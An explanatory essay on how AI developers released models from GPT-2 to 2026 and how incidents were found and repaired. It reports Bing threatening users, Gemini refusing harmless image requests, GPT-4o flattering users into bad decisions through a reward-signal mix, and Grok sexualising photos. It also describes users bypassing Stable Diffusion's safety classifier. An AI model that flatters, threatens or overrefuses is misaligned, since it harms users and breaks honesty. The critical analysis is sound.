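OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a smaller version of GPT-2, with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

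In May OpenAI adopted staged release, a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and look for harm between releases. The last column of the table shows the average credibility score, out of 10, that people in a Cornell University survey gave each version's text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
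| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Between releases, researchers at four American institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI, while OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided likely abusers into three tiers: curious or ideological people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups, such as those working for governments. On the forums they found discussion of misuse, which they attributed to news coverage, and a few explicit plans, but no significant malicious code and no campaign. The people involved understood little about machine learning, and the discussion had subsided by mid-May.

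Watching forums reveals little about the third tier, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, because a government's propagandists do not plan their work in public. The Middlebury Institute, one of the partners, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to write white supremacist or jihadist propaganda. OpenAI released the full model anyway in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the Cornell scores suggested that the full model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the version already public.

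With the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI released a detector that recognised about 95% of the model's text. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in 100 were machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. People would have written about five in six of the flagged articles. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

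Many researchers thought the caution was unjustified. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively, and that some suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, later recalled that people who worked on AI policy had mostly approved. EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but criticized it for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

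The more practical objection was that other people could build the same model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who had made an open copy while at Brown University, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best available detectors of their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that the work was too easy to replicate for the delay to achieve much, but thought the delay might set a useful precedent, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Another replicator, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to its staff and other researchers.

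As far as anyone could observe, the critics were right about GPT-2 itself. Its uneventful release is weaker evidence about whether staged release works as a method. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the method works only if developers can use misuse of one version to predict misuse of the next. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the generated text became more reliable. If so, there might be no misuse of a weak model to warn developers about a stronger one.

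### GPT-3 on OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI chose a different method for GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it began to offer access through an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and receive a reply. The model stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI gave three reasons for this choice: the API would bring in money, most organisations could not afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access. Because both commercial and safety reasons supported the API, outsiders could not tell how much each had influenced the decision.

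In the first two years, access worked roughly like this:

1. A developer applied to join a private test.
2. The developer designed an application, such as a writing aid or a game, and added safeguards. These could include rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make in a given time, checks on users' identities, or a person who approved each output.
3. Before the application opened to the public, OpenAI reviewed it. Reviewers asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the developer would deal with misuse.
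4. OpenAI capped the length of the model's outputs, monitored use and cut off customers who broke its rules.
5. After a safety incident or a major launch, OpenAI carried out a retrospective review.

Step 3 resembles a platform's pre-launch risk review, except that the reviewers worked for the supplier and had no stake in the application's launch date. They favoured narrow uses because a tool that summarises customer feedback is harder to abuse than one that writes anything on request, including spam.

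By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people to read everything. It had to rely on software, samples and reviews of applications. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). It banned some categories of use entirely, including election campaigning and adult content, and explained that its systems could not yet reliably separate harmful from acceptable uses of adult content.

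### What OpenAI learned by March 2022

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) candidly describes how much the misuse of GPT-3 differed from what the company had expected. Since before GPT-2, OpenAI had studied influence operations, in which a government or party covertly spreads political messages, and it designed its first rules and detection systems for GPT-3 mainly around such risks. It then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

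The same forecast led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's outputs, because people had written long misleading articles by hand in past influence operations. OpenAI later let a small number of customers generate longer texts as a pilot, and found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. Some misuse, such as advertising a fake cure or making a racist remark, requires only a short text. OpenAI came to think that short posts that make misleading content look popular might be the greater danger.

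Academic benchmarks did not help much either. OpenAI found that they often measured something too narrow, such as gender bias about occupations, or used prompts unlike those that customers wrote. It built new tests and classifiers based on how customers used its models, and used the classifiers to clean the training data for later models.

The pilot is good evidence for iterative deployment, which relies on real use to reveal risks. Without the pilot, OpenAI might have kept a limit that inconvenienced honest customers while protecting almost nobody. Iterative deployment is also a practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because a developer can still easily change a hosted model while learning about its harms.

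The evidence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI's original list of fears about GPT-2 had included spam and automated abuse, so it erred partly in emphasis, which a better review could have corrected before anyone was harmed. Second, OpenAI counted only the misuse it detected. A crude advertiser is easier to catch than a patient intelligence agency, so the count is not evidence that political manipulation was rare. OpenAI said its approach had reduced harm more than a hands-off one would have, but published no incident figures to support this.

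### Who paid for the lesson

Some of the people harmed while OpenAI learned from deploying GPT-3 had never used it, including anyone who believed an advertisement it generated for a worthless medicine. The best-documented harm was to the players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by the company Latitude in which GPT-3 wrote the story as the player typed.

In early 2021 Latitude learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, OpenAI then changed its policy to forbid such content and gave Latitude very little time to build a filter or adopt OpenAI's own, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. Latitude rushed out a simple filter that blocked many innocent stories, and software wrongly banned some players. Latitude's staff also read private stories to enforce the rules, until complaints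 led the company to stop in August 2021.

Some of those players had not written the offending text. The game could insert a sexual passage by itself, and the player could lose their account for it. Latitude had fine-tuned GPT-3 on stories that included unsafe material. It removed those stories and trained a new model, but the problem continued because, Latitude says, the training data for OpenAI's original model also contained such material.

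Latitude wrote this account after it had changed suppliers, and it had reason to shift some of the blame to OpenAI. But OpenAI's own review agrees with it on the main points. OpenAI admitted that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project, had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have, and had responded slowly to some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Anyone could have predicted without a live trial that some users of an open-ended story game would write about sex, and that a few would write sexual content about children. A rule and a tested filter before launch would have spared the players most of this.

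### DALL-E 2's filtered training data

OpenAI did more in advance for DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, which it first showed to a small group of users in April 2022. The model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI describes how it removed violent and sexual ones before training:

1. Staff defined the categories and collected a few hundred examples of images that belonged in each and images that did not.
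2. They trained classifiers on these examples.
3. People labelled the images that the classifiers found difficult, and the team retrained the classifiers on the new labels.
4. The team ran the classifiers on the whole collection, with thresholds set to catch nearly every bad image at the price of losing many good ones.

The filters removed about 5% of the images, most of them harmless. OpenAI accepted this loss because teaching a model something new later would be much easier than making it forget something it had already learned.

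To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, one on the full collection and one on the filtered one. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but it drew almost only men when asked for "a ceo", while the unfiltered model drew at least some women. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that this was because pictures of women on the internet are more often sexualised, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

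OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more influence in training. A further classifier looked at each image and estimated the probability that it came from the full collection and not the filtered one. The weight was then

weight = P(full collection) ÷ P(filtered collection)

If the first probability is 0.8, the second is 0.2 and the image counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. Early users still flagged biased pictures, and later in 2022 OpenAI changed how the deployed system handled prompts that mentioned a person without specifying a race or gender. It loosened the filters for the next version, partly to reduce the bias against images of women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

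OpenAI also opened DALL-E 2 gradually. In April 2022, about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people had access. OpenAI began adding as many as 1,000 people a week in May and started inviting over a million more in July. By the end of September, DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users. OpenAI credited "an iterative deployment approach" for this expansion in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

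*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users created over 3 million pictures in the first weeks of the preview. Fewer than 0.05% of the pictures they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, which means at most about 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 such pictures. This rate is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out violations that nobody flagged and because OpenAI had picked the earliest users for their trustworthiness.

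A small trial also misses rare harms. If one user in 10,000 would use the model to torment somebody, the chance that a group of 200 includes such a person is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A group of 1.5 million users would include about 150. OpenAI expanded from the first group to the last in less than six months, so it had little time to notice problems at one size before moving to the next.

### Stable Diffusion and downloadable weights

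On 22 August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, released Stable Diffusion, an image model comparable to DALL-E 2. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) pointed out the crucial difference: "they released the whole thing." Anyone could download the weights (the model's learned parameters) and run the model on a home computer with a good graphics card.

Stability AI also planned a staged release, giving the weights to researchers first, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Someone reportedly leaked them on the message board 4chan before the public release, and people there used them to make pornographic fakes of celebrities, as an entry in the AI Incident Database records. Limiting access to researchers is hard to enforce because a single leaked copy can spread to anyone. If 1,000 researchers each have an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the file,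 the chance of at least one leak is over 99%.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards in the public version. The licence made users responsible for ethical and lawful use, and a classifier in the standard software removed undesirable images. According to the announcement, users could readily adjust the classifier's settings.

### Sexual abuse imagery

People soon used Stable Diffusion and models derived from it to make sexual images of real women and of children. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation* described research with Thorn, an American non-profit that fights child sexual abuse, on the increasingly realistic abuse imagery that such open models could produce.

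In December 2023 the observatory found child sexual abuse material in the data used to train Stable Diffusion. The data came from LAION-5B, a public index of links to billions of captioned images. The researchers identified 3,226 suspected instances and had outside experts confirm 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Fewer than one entry in a million was suspect, but Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* noted that hundreds of the images were already known to child-protection groups. The hash matching that platforms had used since 2009 could have found many of these images before anyone trained a model on them.

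Removing abuse images from the training data would not have been enough to stop models from producing them, because a model that has learned from both adult pornography and innocent photographs of children can combine the two. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had previously assumed models produced abuse images this way. To prevent it, a developer has to leave out one of the two kinds of image, as OpenAI tried to do with sexual images for DALL-E 2.

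LAION, the organisation behind the index, took it offline at once and later released a cleaned version (404 Media, 2024). This could not change models already trained on the old index. David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, expected the effects of Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022, to last for some time. He called for models built on it that lacked proper safeguards to be withdrawn, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but other copies remained. That November, a case study by Thorn for the Partnership on AI (2024) reported that people were still using version 1.5 to generate abuse material.

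### Why a developer cannot repair downloaded weights

A hosted service checks each request on the developer's computers, where the user cannot alter the check. A user who downloads the weights controls all the software, including any safety check. Stable Diffusion's standard software generated an image and then passed it to a safety classifier, so a user could edit the code to skip the classifier. Users can also fine-tune the model on a collection of images to extend what it can do, and then share the result. The developer receives no record of any of this and has no account to suspend.

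When a developer releases an improved version of an open-weight model, the old one also remains available. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data from which it had filtered most sexual images. Some users disliked the results and kept using version 1.5. By contrast, when OpenAI improved DALL-E 2's filters, the change applied to all users from their next request.

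In the loss formula from the first section, the developer can no longer shorten t, the time until the harm stops. Sexual images add to I, the harm beyond repair, wherever they come from, because victims cannot retrieve the copies. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) says that abuse material cannot be "un-created". The developer of a hosted model cannot retrieve the copies either, but can at least stop the model from producing more images.

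Other companies, including app stores and the websites that host models, retain some control. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* recommends that hosting websites help reduce the risk. Removing a dangerous model makes it harder for a casual user to find. In Thorn's survey, 70% of the young people who admitted making fake nudes of others had downloaded the apps they used from their device's app store. Such measures would do little against a determined offender who already has the file, but most of these teenagers were not so determined.

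### The case for open release

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, acknowledged that some people would misuse the model but thought AI experts were "paternalistic" not to trust society with it. He also argued that free access lets the community develop countermeasures, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. Cohen had made a similar argument about detectors for GPT-2. Open release also lets researchers and small companies build on a model without asking its developer for permission, and protects them from sudden changes in a supplier's policy, such as the one that affected AI Dungeon.

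Because LAION-5B was public, Stanford researchers could search it and found suspected child sexual abuse material in the dataset from which Stable Diffusion's training images were drawn. Outsiders could not search DALL-E 2's training data, so they had to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well its filters had worked.

Hugh Zhang argued against secrecy in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient in 2019. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once everybody knows what it can do. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few then knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang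 would still have allowed a short delay before release, with a fixed end date.

The argument is persuasive for fake news but fails for sexual images, because a girl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her is harmed even if they all know it is fake. A 19-year-old in Thorn's research said such pictures "affect someone the same way as normal ones." In the same survey, one teenager in 17 reported having been a victim. Zhang wrote about text, and in 2019 few people expected the first widespread harm from open models to come from pictures.

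The remaining defence is that someone else would soon have released a similar model. This was plausible in 2022, as it had been for GPT-2. It would reduce the harm that any one release adds, but it wouldn't excuse leaving out easy precautions. Stability AI could have trained the model on cleaner data and released it a few months later with most of the same benefits.

### Safeguards before open release, up to 2026

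No one can repair open weights after release, so a developer has to finish its safety work beforehand. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network, told the American standards agency NIST that they were preparing child-safety measures and securing commitments from companies to adopt them. Ten companies signed in April 2024, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Stability AI, Mistral and Civitai, which publish or host open weights.

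The commitments cover three stages. During development, a company removes abuse material from its training data and tests whether the model can produce any. At deployment, it scans prompts and outputs. Afterwards, it maintains these protections as abusers change their methods. Only the first stage fully protects an open model, because whoever downloads the weights decides whether to scan prompts and outputs. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that hasn't signed them can still publish a model trained on unfiltered data.

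In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It had filtered some dangerous chemical and biological material out of the training data. Before release, its staff also fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and compared the result with the company's capability thresholds. This is a much better test than asking the finished model dangerous questions, since an attacker would retrain it too. But the test still measures only what OpenAI's staff could achieve in 2025, and the weights will be available to people who have better methods later.

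Filtering the training data may be a more durable protection than training a model to refuse. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a model trained without texts on biological weapons still lacked knowledge of the subject after extensive fine-tuning, which overcame refusal training much sooner. The model could, however, use such information if someone put it in the prompt.

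Companies were still publishing the weights of new models in late 2026. People were also asking whether hosted models were safe to release, as OpenAI had asked about GPT-2. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some models were too powerful ever to release.

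## Chatbots in public use: incidents and repairs, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and other companies soon added chatbots to their search engines and social media apps. These chatbots run on their developers' computers, so a developer can repair them after launch. It can tighten a filter, restore an earlier model, or change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Some of these repairs take only hours to make, but in the incidents below, noticing the fault and deciding to repair it usually took longer.

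### Bing's long conversations, 2023

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. It let people in gradually from a waiting list. Staff had red-teamed the chatbot, and Microsoft had tested earlier versions with some users, including some in India. One user complained on a Microsoft forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude.

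The worst replies came in long conversations. Bing insisted to one user that the year was still 2022 and threatened another. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a transcript of a two-hour chat in which Bing declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and admitted that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. Its testers had probably tried too few conversations that long.

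On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. It then raised the limits in small steps as it improved the model, and let users choose between more creative and more precise replies. The limit was crude, but most people found what they wanted within five questions.

### Gemini's pictures of people, 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot, soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024. The company had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of image models, such as the lack of variety among the people in DALL-E 2's images.

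Google overcorrected when it tuned Gemini to show a range of people. When users asked for German soldiers of 1943, Gemini drew some of them as Black or Asian, and it refused some harmless requests for pictures of white people. Users shared the results on social media, and on 22 February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, explained that Google had not accounted for requests where a range of people would clearly be wrong, and that the model had become more cautious than Google intended.

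Google began restoring its chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people at the end of August, first for paying subscribers and with a new image model. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also promised a better launch process and more red teaming. The fault was in a safeguard, and testers can easily miss such faults when they concentrate on malicious requests. A few dozen ordinary requests for historical scenes would probably have exposed it.

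### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people and agree with them at the expense of the truth. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failed launch in more detail than companies usually give.

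#### What OpenAI checked

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four kinds of check:

1. Offline evaluations: staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions to measure its maths, coding, conversation and personality.
2. Expert testing: experienced staff chatted with the model to judge whether it was helpful and respectful. They called these sessions "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations: staff tested mainly whether a malicious user could do harm with the model, and also how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide. A bad result could block the launch. OpenAI also had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them mostly to track progress.
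4. A/B test: a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

Outside testers also red-team major new models. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, tried GPT-4o before its original launch in 2024. OpenAI reserved this step for its most advanced models and risky new features, so a routine update could skip it.

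#### How the flattery arose

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. This signal and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

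Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea, and the model can answer honestly or flatter them. Each answer's total score is a weighted average of the main signal and signals of user approval.

| Invented scores | Main signal | User approval | Total, 20% weight on approval | Total, 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
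| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

If one change to training puts 20% of the weight on approval, the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 40%, which reverses the order. A developer that tested each change separately would approve both.

#### Why the checks passed it

The offline evaluations looked good because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy. But nobody had turned that rule into a test that an update had to pass. The safety evaluations did not catch the problem either, because they mainly tested for malicious use rather than for harm to users whom a chatbot flatters into bad decisions.

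The A/B test gave a positive result because users liked the new version. OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so the test was likely to favour the behaviour that had gone wrong. A short trial also cannot show whether someone regrets a decision a month later.

Only the expert testers noticed a problem. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none identified the problem as sycophancy. Because the measurements were good, OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

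OpenAI's decision to launch the update was understandable, because a company that held back every update that made a tester uneasy would launch very little. But OpenAI could have investigated the unease with little effort by delaying the update a few days and having staff ask the model's opinion of some obviously bad plans.

#### The rollback

OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users then reported. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation it insisted he was a messenger from God.

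By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid new faults.

OpenAI acted much faster than Facebook, which took about three years to stop giving extra weight to angry reactions. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if the update had seriously harmed even one in 100,000 of them, that would have been 5,000 people. The rollback also could not undo what users had already done on ChatGPT's advice, such as giving up a medicine. OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the update had harmed.

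#### The new launch rules

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality faults, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes run an "alpha" trial with volunteers. It said it would announce small updates as well as large ones and list their known limitations.

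OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The thumbs-up signal had looked like a minor adjustment, as had Facebook's extra points for emoji reactions. That conclusion is a warning for any company that sorts changes by their apparent importance, as Meta does when it has software do most of its risk reviews.

Outsiders have found it hard to check whether OpenAI kept its promises. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* provided some evidence, reporting results from new tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may be delusional.

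OpenAI found it harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether than to roll back one version of it. When the company replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Replacing the model protected some users but distressed others, some of whom had grown attached to its warm manner.

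### Meta's chatbot rules, 2025

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had each missed a fault before launch, whereas reviewers at Meta approved written rules that permitted harmful behaviour. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. It allowed them to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had the company's chief ethicist.

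Meta confirmed that the document was real, called the examples mistaken, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Nobody outside the company knows how many such conversations took place. Later that month, Meta began training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In January 2026, it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed parental controls. Georgetown Law (2025) also cites a letter in which 44 attorneys general pressed AI executives about chatbots' harm to children and teenagers.

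Several departments approved Meta's document, and pre-launch reviews on platforms are meant to secure this kind of approval. It did not protect children because the standard itself was wrong. Publishing such rules would help, since a parent needs no technical knowledge to object to this one.

### Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025 to 2026

Around Christmas 2025, X let its users alter any photograph on the site by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Neither company has published an account of its checks before launch. They had a warning that August, when a journalist at The Verge tried Grok's new video tool and received topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

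Users soon began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these totals from a random sample of 20,000 images, and it counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones.

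On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images with Grok in replies, which reduced the number of possible abusers but did not protect their victims. Five days later, X announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters then tested Grok and found that it still often produced sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

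Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened an investigation. On 26 January the European Commission began investigating, among other things, whether X had assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the site, as the Digital Services Act requires for critical changes.

Of these five cases, Grok's was the easiest to foresee, because people had used Stable Diffusion for the same purpose since 2022. Unlike Stability AI, xAI ran the model on its own computers and could have blocked such requests from the first day.

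| Case | Who made the fault public | Launch to first repair | Launch to fuller repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | Users and journalists | 10 days | Gradual |
| Gemini | Users | 21 days | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Users | 3 days | 5 days |
| Meta's rules | Reuters, from a leak | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok | Users and journalists | About 2 weeks | About 3 weeks, incomplete |

OpenAI repaired GPT-4o fastest partly because it had a working earlier version to restore. Google's feature was new, so Google could only switch it off and rebuild it. Rollback is therefore a much better safeguard for an update than for a first launch.

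### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update mentions that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. In October 2025 the company published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into people, using a total of about 800 million weekly users:

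| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people. The rates also depend heavily on whether one counts users or messages. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that signs of psychosis or mania appeared in only 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them.

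#### What the estimates can show

Conditions this rare are hard to count. If the software that searches for psychosis wrongly flags one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 0.05% of users, and the true rate would be closer to 0.02% than 0.07%. The software could also miss people whose delusions sound like ordinary religious or political beliefs, which would make the true rate higher.

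The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users. To judge the product, an outsider needs to know whether its replies helped or harmed these people.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, the share of replies that fell short of its standards dropped by 65% to 80%. But OpenAI set those standards itself, and the clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

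Multiplying the failure rate in tests by the number of distressed users doesn't give the number of bad replies in daily use. According to the OpenAI addendum, the company built the new tests from cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent normal traffic.

Georgetown Law criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it had identified the conversations, and for not explaining why it had left out other problems such as drug addiction. OpenAI had not committed to updating the figures regularly, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. A better classifier will give different results, and a later fall in the percentages could come from a new definition.

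#### Adler's demand for regular figures

Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, made a similar complaint in a New York Times essay the day after the estimates appeared. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. According to a version of the essay in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler's team had once delayed allowing erotica because some users were becoming intensely attached to chatbots and the company had no good tools for managing the risk. Adler thought Altman had given little evidence that the risk was gone.

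Adler believed that OpenAI wanted to handle these problems responsibly, but asked how the public could know it had fixed them without taking the company's word for it. He urged OpenAI to publish recurring transparency reports, according to the news site GMX. One set of percentages can't show a trend, and a company that chooses when to publish can wait for a month with good results. YouTube's violative view rate is informative mainly because YouTube has published it every quarter for years, including quarters when it rose.

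In February 2026, OpenAI published its next general update on the subject. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave the number of weekly users as more than 900 million but contained no new estimates of distress. If the shares of users in OpenAI's earlier estimates had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would have shown signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would have shown signs of suicidal planning.

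The February update announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long chats, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. Bing's users had run into a similar weakness two and a half years earlier.

#### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI. They claimed that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also claimed that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Raine had got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

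Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions. Garcia v. Character Technologies, a similar case against another chatbot company, came earlier. By February 2026 a court had coordinated some of the ChatGPT cases into one California proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were planning to file more. The lawsuits may reveal what OpenAI's staff knew before each launch, as the trials of Meta did. They are much less useful for estimating how often ChatGPT harms people, because families sue over the worst outcomes.

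### How developers find misuse after launch

Platforms learn about much of their abuse from users who report other people's posts. A conversation with a chatbot usually has no second person to complain, so the developer has to look for misuse itself. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. Software scans conversations and account behaviour. It includes classifiers, models that reason about the text, lists of blocked terms, and hash matching for known illegal files.
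2. Trained staff look at what the software has flagged, along with the rest of the conversation and the user's earlier behaviour.
3. They dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones.
4. If investigators find an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, OpenAI tells the police.
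5. A banned user can appeal.

Step 2 matters because someone writing a novel and someone planning a murder may ask the same question about poison. This step also means OpenAI's staff read some private conversations, as Latitude's staff did with AI Dungeon.

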